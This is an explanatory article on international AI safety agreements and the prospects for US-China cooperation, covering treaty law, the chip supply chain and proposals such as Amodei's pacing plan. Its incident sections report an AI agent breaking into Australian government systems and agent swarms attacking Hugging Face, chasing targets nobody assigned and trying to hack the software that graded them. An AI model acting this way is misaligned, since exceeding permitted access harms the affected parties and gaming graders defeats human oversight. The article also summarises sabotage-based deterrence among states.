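# International agreements on AI safety, and cooperation between governments whose values differ

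## How states bind themselves, and who builds the most advanced AI

International agreements on AI safety are commitments between governments to prevent or limit the harm that advanced AI could do across borders. Many researchers, officials and company leaders think the worst of these harms call for an agreement that binds every country able to build the most capable systems, especially the United States and China. These two countries compete in trade, military power and AI, and each publicly condemns much of what the other does at home and abroad. How far an agreement between them could go depends partly on international law, which governs how states come to have obligations to one another, and partly on the structure of the AI industry, which a few companies dominate.

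### How a treaty comes to bind

No authority stands above national governments. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China are among the five members that can veto its decisions, and the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. A state's obligations to others therefore come mainly from what it has accepted. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, a treaty binds an outside state only if that state expressly agrees in writing. The exception is customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they think the law requires it. Custom can bind a state that never signed the treaty in which a rule first appeared, but it usually forms slowly, and hardly any of it is specific to AI.

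States can consent to a treaty without being on friendly terms or sharing an idea of justice. The preamble to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presents treaties as a means of cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems", and two states can conclude one even if they have no diplomatic relations. Consent can also be valid when a state is under some pressure. A treaty is void if a party obtained it by the threat or use of force contrary to the UN Charter, but as written, that rule does not cover trade sanctions or the withholding of technology.

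Suppose that the United States, China and twenty other states want to ban the training of AI systems above a certain size. Their representatives negotiate a text, adopt it either unanimously or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote, and then sign it. For a treaty this important, signing normally settles the wording but does not yet bind the state to the treaty. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed the ban and then hurried to finish a giant training run before the ban took effect would arguably breach that duty.

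When a state ratifies a treaty, it tells the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify. The interval can last indefinitely. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and still has not ratified it, although it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

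Even a treaty that many states have ratified may not yet be in force. The parties choose the condition for its entry into force, and if they choose none, it takes effect only once every negotiating state has consented. Treaties with many parties commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require those of particular states. In the imagined ban, the United States and China would probably each insist that the other's ratification be required, since neither would want to stop while the other went on. Such a requirement gives each named state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 listed states, and several of them have not ratified it.

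Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. They can usually leave, though, and most arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice. If a treaty has no such clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

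Breaching a treaty also has consequences, but the other parties have to impose them. If one state violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty. A single party can also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one in which such a breach "radically changes the position of every party". A ban on building dangerous AI would very likely qualify, since each party's restraint makes sense only if the others show it as well. After a serious violation, the law would therefore let the other parties stop observing the ban, but it provides no police force to stop the violator.

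### Treaties, political commitments and technical standards

A document's name does not show whether it is legally binding. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, an instrument is a treaty if states or international organisations conclude it in writing, under international law, with the intention of creating legal rights and duties. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty by this definition, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not, because the governments that adopted it meant only to state aspirations.

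A document of the Rio kind is a political commitment, in which governments promise something without making it a legal duty. US federal regulations make the same distinction and give as an example the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord in which Western and Soviet-bloc states made promises on borders, security and human rights. Governments often prefer this form. The United States' *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a submission to the UN commission that works on international law, names flexibility as the principal advantage, since states can record a shared understanding with little procedure. In the US, such commitments don't need a Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* says they still carry significant moral and political incentives to comply. The declarations that governments have issued at AI summits since 2023 are political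 commitments.

A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something. A body such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards institutes, usually drafts it with engineers from industry. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law, contract or treaty requires it, but standards would still matter a good deal to an AI treaty. A ban on training runs above a certain size means little until the parties agree on how to measure that size, and two laboratories that test the same model by different methods can reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous.

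### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. No system does so yet, although some already surpass the best people at particular tasks. Treaty drafts usually use the abbreviation ASI, for artificial superintelligence, while the US administration has used SI since September 2026.

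Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in total arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in numbers of chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training, and in practice sustains perhaps 40% of that. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or a little over three months on 30,000 such chips. Work on that scale needs a large building and a lot of electricity, which is why so many proposals for an agreement begin with compute.

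The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models. Their nearest competitors are Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, build capable models but have not led. The leading American companies keep their best models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on their own servers. The leading Chinese companies have mostly released theirs as open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

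Estimates of how far the Chinese models trail depend on what the tester measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026.

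Government testers have tended to find a wider gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model, released in June, level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. The detailed scores help explain the disagreement. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the leading American models on public mathematics tests, where nearly all the models scored above 95%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Public tests can leak into training data, and easy ones cannot separate strong models, so the private test is probably a better measure of performance on difficult work.

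The gap in offensive computer skills seems to have narrowed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as measuring a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Two things make even a careful estimate of the gap uncertain. Companies may hold stronger models that they have not released, as Raschka points out, and some Chinese progress may depend on American models. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of this progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which a developer can do by training its own model on another's answers. These legislators want a tougher policy towards China, but if they are even partly right, the published gap understates how far behind the Chinese companies would be on their own. The evidence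 suggests that the gap between released models is somewhere between three and eight months. That is short by the standards of treaties, since the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is itself three months.

### Why so few places make the chips

The supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated than the supply of models. American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the chips that train frontier AI. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. The high-speed memory beside the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

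Cost and accumulated skill explain most of this. ASML's machines make light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and guide the light with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades turning the idea into a product. A leading chip factory costs roughly $20 billion, and a manufacturer learns only by practice how to get a high share of working chips from each wafer. A newcomer has to spend on this scale for years before its chips can compete, and most of TSMC's former rivals have stopped trying to make the most advanced chips.

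China is trying to produce advanced AI chips domestically. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines, so each working chip is more expensive to produce. The United States and its allies restrict the sale of the best chips and chipmaking machines to China, which gives them leverage in any negotiation but also gives China a strong motive to make its own. For now, an agreement among a few companies in a few countries could still cover most of the world's new frontier compute.

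### Four dangers under one name

Washington and Beijing both express concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), but governments can mean quite different things by "AI safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so even a joint statement may differ in meaning between its English and Chinese versions.

Loss of control is the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct it or shut it down. If the system were capable enough, the harm would spread beyond the country that built it, and no government stands to gain from such a loss of control.

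Misuse by criminals or terrorists is a more immediate risk. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required developing working software exploits, and the model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can remove its refusals anyway. Governments share an interest in keeping such help from terrorists, although several want the same hacking capabilities for their own intelligence services.

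Military use of AI risks accidents and escalation. A targeting system may mistake a civilian aircraft for a bomber, or two automated defences may react to each other faster than any commander can intervene, and either could turn a crisis into a war that neither side chose. Governments fear these accidents but value the weapons, so they seek rules of conduct more readily than limits on the technology.

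Governments also use AI against their own people, for surveillance, censorship and tracking dissidents. The same governments that pose this danger would have to sign any agreement to limit it, and they may describe these practices as public security.

Proposals for a binding agreement among all states able to build frontier AI mainly address loss of control. They usually cover catastrophic misuse too, because limiting the most capable systems also limits what a terrorist could obtain. Military accidents have mostly been discussed in separate talks, and most of the proposals leave out domestic repression. Omitting repression makes an agreement easier to reach, but it is also why some people object to one.

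Do all these states need to join an agreement, or could a smaller group, or the companies themselves, control the danger? If all the states are needed, can rivals who distrust each other reach an agreement and keep to it? And if they can, is it acceptable for a government to compromise with one it believes is unjust to secure that agreement?

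## The argument that AI safety needs an agreement among all countries

The argument for a universal agreement, which would bind every state able to create the danger and eventually all states, has four premises. First, advanced AI could do catastrophic harm across borders. Second, one careless developer anywhere may be enough to cause it. Third, competition makes it harder over time for any state or company to hold back alone. Fourth, an agreement would lower the risk more than any alternative would. Someone can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because an agreement that one side secretly broke might leave the world worse off than no agreement.

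### Whether AI could cause a catastrophe across borders

The nearest thing to an official scientific view comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of independent experts from all five UN regions. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published on July 1, 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence to regulate well, but may not get conclusive evidence until it is too late to use it.

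Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. This statement gives no probability, and someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could agree with it. But it means that nobody can yet make the kind of safety case that regulators demand for a new nuclear reactor.

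An incident in Australia shows, on a small scale, how an AI system can cross a border. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. It reached four government systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened non-public files as well as public ones.

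OpenAI found the activity only in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation records. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email the next day, alerted the country's signals intelligence agency on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose them (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

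The breach is therefore poor evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe, but much better evidence that a system run by a company in one country can enter another government's computers and that the victim may not find out for months. Australia, which does not build frontier AI, depended on the company's goodwill to learn what had happened.

OpenAI had been checking its records because of a larger incident in July, when a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the software that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats this as a warning for the whole industry. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents there. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal,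 but he worries that a more capable swarm, equally badly aligned, could within six to twelve months take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Sceptics can accept the facts of both incidents and still reject that forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, probably make the best case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power. A system that can plan an attack still needs money, equipment, access and usually people's help, and societies have long experience of protecting themselves against clever adversaries. New technologies also spread slowly, because organisations change slowly, which gives institutions decades to adapt. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) applies similar reasoning to war, arguing that a drone requires minerals,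 factories, engineers and trained military units, however high a model's benchmark score. Sceptics can add that nobody has a tested method for estimating the probability of an unprecedented event, so advocates of a treaty are asking governments to give up large and fairly certain benefits on the basis of guesses.

This is a good reply to stories in which an AI system quickly takes over the world by being clever. It is weaker against computer attacks and engineered diseases, where the targets are already exposed and an attacker needs relatively little equipment. Slow adoption does not protect against these, since Australia did not have to adopt anything for the agent to get in. The expectation of having decades to adapt also looks less safe than in 2025. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build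 their successors.

The argument requires only a modest probability of disaster. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills five million people is an expected loss of 50,000 lives. That would justify an expensive agreement, though not one at any price, and the sceptics' doubts should considerably affect how much a government is willing to pay.

### Whether one careless developer is enough

Economists call a good public if its provider cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's use of it leaves just as much for others. Freedom from an AI catastrophe would be a public good for the whole world. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose effort decides the result, because that determines how much cooperation they need.

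Suppose n countries make efforts x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>, and everyone receives an amount G of the good. For a best-shot good, G is the largest of the efforts. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country could save everyone by deflecting it, even if the others did nothing. For a weakest-link good, G is the smallest of the efforts. Smallpox could return to any country as long as it survived in one, so the world was not rid of it until health workers ended the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977.

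Barrett uses the term "mutual restraint" for a good that depends on states not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. As with disease eradication, the least cooperative state can spoil the result, but its motives are different. A country that still has smallpox suffers from it and will usually vaccinate if others pay for the vaccine, whereas a country that gives up a weapon loses something it wants, and may want it even more once its rivals have given it up. Money and advice can therefore help a country eliminate a disease, but restraint usually requires inspections and some penalty for cheating.

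AI safety contains elements of all three. Safety research is close to best-shot, because one laboratory's method for making models reliably follow their makers' intentions could help every other laboratory that chose to use it. Some people hope that the first superintelligence, if safe, could protect the world against later unsafe ones, which would make safety as a whole a best-shot good. Without such a protector, avoiding a loss of control depends on every developer who could cause one.

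The risk that remains under an incomplete agreement depends partly on how dangerous the developers outside it are. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. If nine of them join an agreement that cuts their risk to 0.1% and the tenth does not change, the total falls to about 1.9%. Such a large reduction would be impossible if safety were a pure weakest-link good, determined entirely by the least safe developer. But if the tenth developer is reckless and has an 8% risk, the same agreement among the other nine lowers the total only from 16% to 8.8%.

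So it matters a great deal who stays outside. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), a discussion between two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht says that if one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk". This is plausible if the developer is at the frontier and takes few precautions, but it is an exaggeration for a typical one. However, the arithmetic leaves out an effect that favours Leicht's view. Strict rules in most places would give researchers and investors a reason to move to the place without them, and the agreement would then increase the risk from the outsider.

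The second premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than its advocates often claim. One careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster, but an agreement without that developer can still be worth having. A company at the frontier loses revenue by slowing down, and its government loses power, so AI safety looks more like a nuclear test ban than like the campaign against smallpox.

### Whether a company or country can hold back alone

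Some restraint survives competition and even spreads through it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In September 2026, Anthropic promised, without waiting for anyone else, to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours.

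But accepting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing its progress, which would lose it customers and perhaps its place among the leading companies. Amodei leaves limits on the speed of progress to coordination among companies, and some of that coordination would need government support to be legal. Many people in the industry seem to agree that nobody can limit the speed alone. Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

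By Bauschard's account, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, because slowing down more would let China pull ahead. Amodei also writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Tests of released models put the American lead at three to eight months. Even if the United States gave up its whole lead to work on safety, it would gain less than a year. China would have to slow down too to provide the rest of the time.

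The case for unilateral restraint is stronger if Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models, as the House Homeland Security Committee believes. An American slowdown would then slow them too, so the United States could slow down for longer than its measured lead suggests. Nobody knows how much longer, and a government that feared China would be unlikely to rely on this. Competition may therefore leave room for some restraint, but it limits measures that require a large sacrifice, such as a slowdown.

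### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

Amodei's essay of September 12 set off the most prominent public argument so far about whether to slow AI down. He proposes to "pace" the frontier, which means giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so, while training continues. The first step is embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible and they can verify compliance.

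In the third step, Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, a condition China was bound to dislike. He writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and success would let China dominate democracies militarily.

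Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* was blunter and called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

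These replies reject containment more clearly than they reject safety. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, note that around the same time the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build a dialogue on AI. In the Carnegie discussion, Scott Singer suggests that China's stance reflects present geopolitics and may change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is a reasonable guess, but an agreement would then depend on such evidence, which the UN panel warns may arrive too late.

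President Donald Trump attacked the plan, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Grech, he also called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The serious argument behind his attack, which Leavy (2026) endorses in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is that an American law binds American companies but not Chinese ones, so any delay it causes helps China. This argument is not new in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to technology executives and investors, including Marc Andreessen, who wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

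The strength of Trump's objection depends on the regulation. Lighter rules require companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models can help to cause mass casualties, and report the results. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that complying with such rules costs very little compared with a training run. They are very unlikely to lose America the race, though a compulsory slowdown might. But Trump objects to one-sided restraint, so his objection doesn't apply to limits that China verifiably accepts as well. If he is right that an American slowdown would help China, that is a reason to want China inside the agreement. His administration has since moved some way towards Amodei's first step, as the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar measures for the whole industry.

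A third group distrusts those proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A general slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, and countries have the same suspicion of each other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to hold back China's progress to win a mutual slowdown. On this view chip controls are something to bargain with, but Amodei wants to keep them in place during the cooperation, which gives China less reason to cooperate.

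Amodei has little confidence that China will agree to stop. In November he described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In December he wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, and that the chances of this were "very low" but "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

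### The rival strategies

The last premise is a comparison, so it needs something to compare an agreement with. There are three serious candidates.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described a strategy he called "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and deny its adversaries the hardware to keep up. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually give up the contest in return for the same benefits. Anthropic has argued for the main parts of this strategy ever since. In a statement for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it said that democratic societies must lead in AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the US Senate, called access to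 chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

The entente is attractive because it doesn't require trusting Beijing, but the coalition has to stay ahead permanently. *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that getting to powerful AI first settles little, because a good outcome for the United States might require stopping China from ever reaching a certain level of AI capability. Chip controls probably cannot do this. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that they can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

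The lead might also provoke the conflict it is supposed to deter. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. In Bauschard's example, Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could. The members of the entente would also be building dangerous systems quickly, so the entente does nothing directly to reduce the risk that a democracy loses control of its own AI.

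The second strategy tries to make the fear of a rival's lead stabilising. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that no great power would let another build a superintelligence that could dominate it. A threatened state would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with spying and covert interference with training runs, then cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bombing the data centres. Knowing this, each state would refrain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It marked a quick change of emphasis for Wang, who less than two months earlier, according to Transformer, had taken out a full-page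 newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

Deterrence needs no treaty or goodwill, and each side has its own reasons to carry out the threat. But each side must be able to see what the other is doing. Spies and satellites can find a giant new data centre, but they may miss a better training method, or a company using AI to speed up its research inside buildings it already has. States would also have to know roughly which projects would bring an attack. Otherwise, one might bomb an ordinary commercial training run, and an attack on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make their escalation ladders clear and build large data centres away from cities. Two governments that tell each other which projects they will tolerate have something close to an informal agreement.

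The third strategy is to let AI spread widely and strengthen the world's defences. Its supporters expect well-meaning users to outnumber malicious ones, and think a world with many capable systems is safer than one where a few companies or governments control them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a single leak can defeat attempts to confine a technology, whereas secure software and good public health systems help against many threats at once. The idea is promising in computer security, because a company that uses AI to find a flaw in its software can send the repair to a billion machines within days.

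Biology is a harder case. According to the news digest news.baeke.info (2026), Amodei largely agreed with an open letter in favour of open-weight models but disputed its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that capable models might soon help people turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defences would take years to build. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. Diffusion does even less to prevent loss of control. In the ten-developer calculation, it raises the number of developers, and nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. Still, Chinese companies already release their models' weights, so the world will need better defences whether or not governments reach an agreement.

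The clear advantage of an agreement over these alternatives is that it could slow every leading developer at once. LawAI, a research organisation, describes a trade in which each side gives up the hope of stable global dominance and in return faces a much lower risk of being dominated, while growth, science and medicine can still advance. The drawbacks are considerable, however. Supporters of a strict treaty admit that it would forgo useful capabilities, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. An agreement would probably reduce the danger more than any of the alternatives if both sides kept it, but if one side could cheat undetected for a year, at least the side that had complied would see the entente as the better choice in retrospect.

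Governments can compete and cooperate at the same time. Amodei's plan already combines chip controls with negotiation, and AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends competing with China while cooperating on shared threats, arguing that China will develop advanced AI even if it remains behind.

### Which countries the argument covers

People who say that AI safety needs "all countries" may mean any of three groups, and the four premises do not support them equally.

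The smallest agreement would be between the United States and China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the two governments to start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University quoted by ABC News, proposes a more modest first step, in which Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping need only create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Since American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models, an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the present danger, and it would also be the quickest to negotiate.

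The next group is every state able to build the dangerous systems, and the premise about the careless developer supports an agreement among these states. The group will grow as training requires less compute. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, roughly the rate that researchers measured for language models up to 2023. After four years, a training run that now occupies 30,000 chips for three months would need about 370 chips for the same period, which many universities could afford. An agreement that limits the making and sale of chips could delay this, but countries in the chip supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, would have to join.

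Most states could not build frontier AI, but a company that disliked the rules could put its data centre in one that had not signed the agreement. Other states have a claim to take part because they could be harmed, as Australia found. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governing them must involve countries outside a democratic coalition. It proposes a process in the UN General Assembly that gives the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. It also proposes a widely accepted body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

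Negotiations among more than 190 governments are slow, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, could block the result. The argument's premises support starting with an agreement between those two that other countries can join. But that agreement would cover less of the danger each year as training became cheaper, so the two countries would have only a few years to bring in the rest.

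## What the proposed agreements would require

Proposals for an international agreement range from a duty to report accidents to a single world laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The modest ones would be easier to agree on but would leave companies free to build superintelligence. The ambitious ones would remove that freedom, but would require states to give up money, secrecy and independence.

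### Reporting accidents

The least demanding proposal is that governments warn each other when an AI system has caused harm abroad or come close to it. One model is the nuclear convention that states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. It obliges a government to notify any country a nuclear accident could affect, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. Each government judges for itself whether an accident on its territory is serious enough to report. The incident channel between the United States and China is a step of this kind.

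An AI notification agreement would help only partly with cases like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI took almost two months to discover what its agent had done, so a duty to notify would have shortened only the last four weeks or so of the delay. To shorten the rest, a treaty would have to make governments require their companies to record what their agents do and search those records promptly. Even this stronger treaty would not require anyone to stop building AI systems. It would help countries learn from each other's accidents, but that is useful only if they are still able to learn after the first very serious one.

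### Certifying countries

Common safety standards would require more of governments, because each would have to regulate its own companies to a level agreed with others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum standards for the oversight of AI developers and check whether each country's regulator applied them. National regulators would still supervise the developers, so a company would not have to open its code to foreign inspectors.

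Civil aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national authorities, which inspect the airlines. Under the AI plan, member states would penalize an uncertified country by refusing imports whose supply chains include its AI, and could also refuse to sell it AI chips. If a small state let one company skip its safety tests, all of the state's exporters might suffer, so the state would have a strong reason to discipline the company.

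This should work well against a country that hopes to attract data centres with lax rules. It would be much weaker against the United States or China, since few members could afford to stop buying Chinese goods that AI had helped to design or make. The plan also leaves out military AI. A certificate shows only that a country enforces the agreed standards, which may not be strict enough to prevent a loss of control over AI.

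### Red lines

A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that an agreement forbids outright. The best-known appeal for such bans is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2025. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines by the end of 2026 and to create an independent body to implement them. Governments have a few weeks left and will almost certainly miss that date. Within days of the announcement, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

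The Call leaves the choice of red lines to governments but gives examples. Some concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, social scoring or nuclear warfare. Others concern behaviours, or things a system should never do even if asked, such as copying itself autonomously.

A government can keep a promise about its own uses of AI by restraining its officials, but it can keep a promise that no AI system on its territory will ever copy itself only if developers can guarantee how their systems behave. At present they can't. OpenAI, for example, did not intend its agent to break into the Medicare portal. A red line on behaviour therefore needs a second rule that says what tests a developer must pass before it may train or release a model, and most of the bargaining would be about that rule. Red lines on surveillance are easier to define but harder to accept for governments that rely on it,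 and insisting on them could drive away governments the agreement needs.

### Limits on capability, and what to measure

Limits on how capable AI may become would directly constrain the leading companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They accept that superintelligence may come, but want to restrict how far it exceeds people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argue the rules must be shared because a cautious laboratory would otherwise fall behind.

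The proposal is addressed to laboratories, although governments could write the same idea into a treaty. As Constantin points out, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the proposal as it stands, because a laboratory cannot break a limit that has no set value and no one to judge compliance. The underlying principle deserves more credit, because a limit that moves only when someone has shown adequate safeguards can still hold a company back for years.

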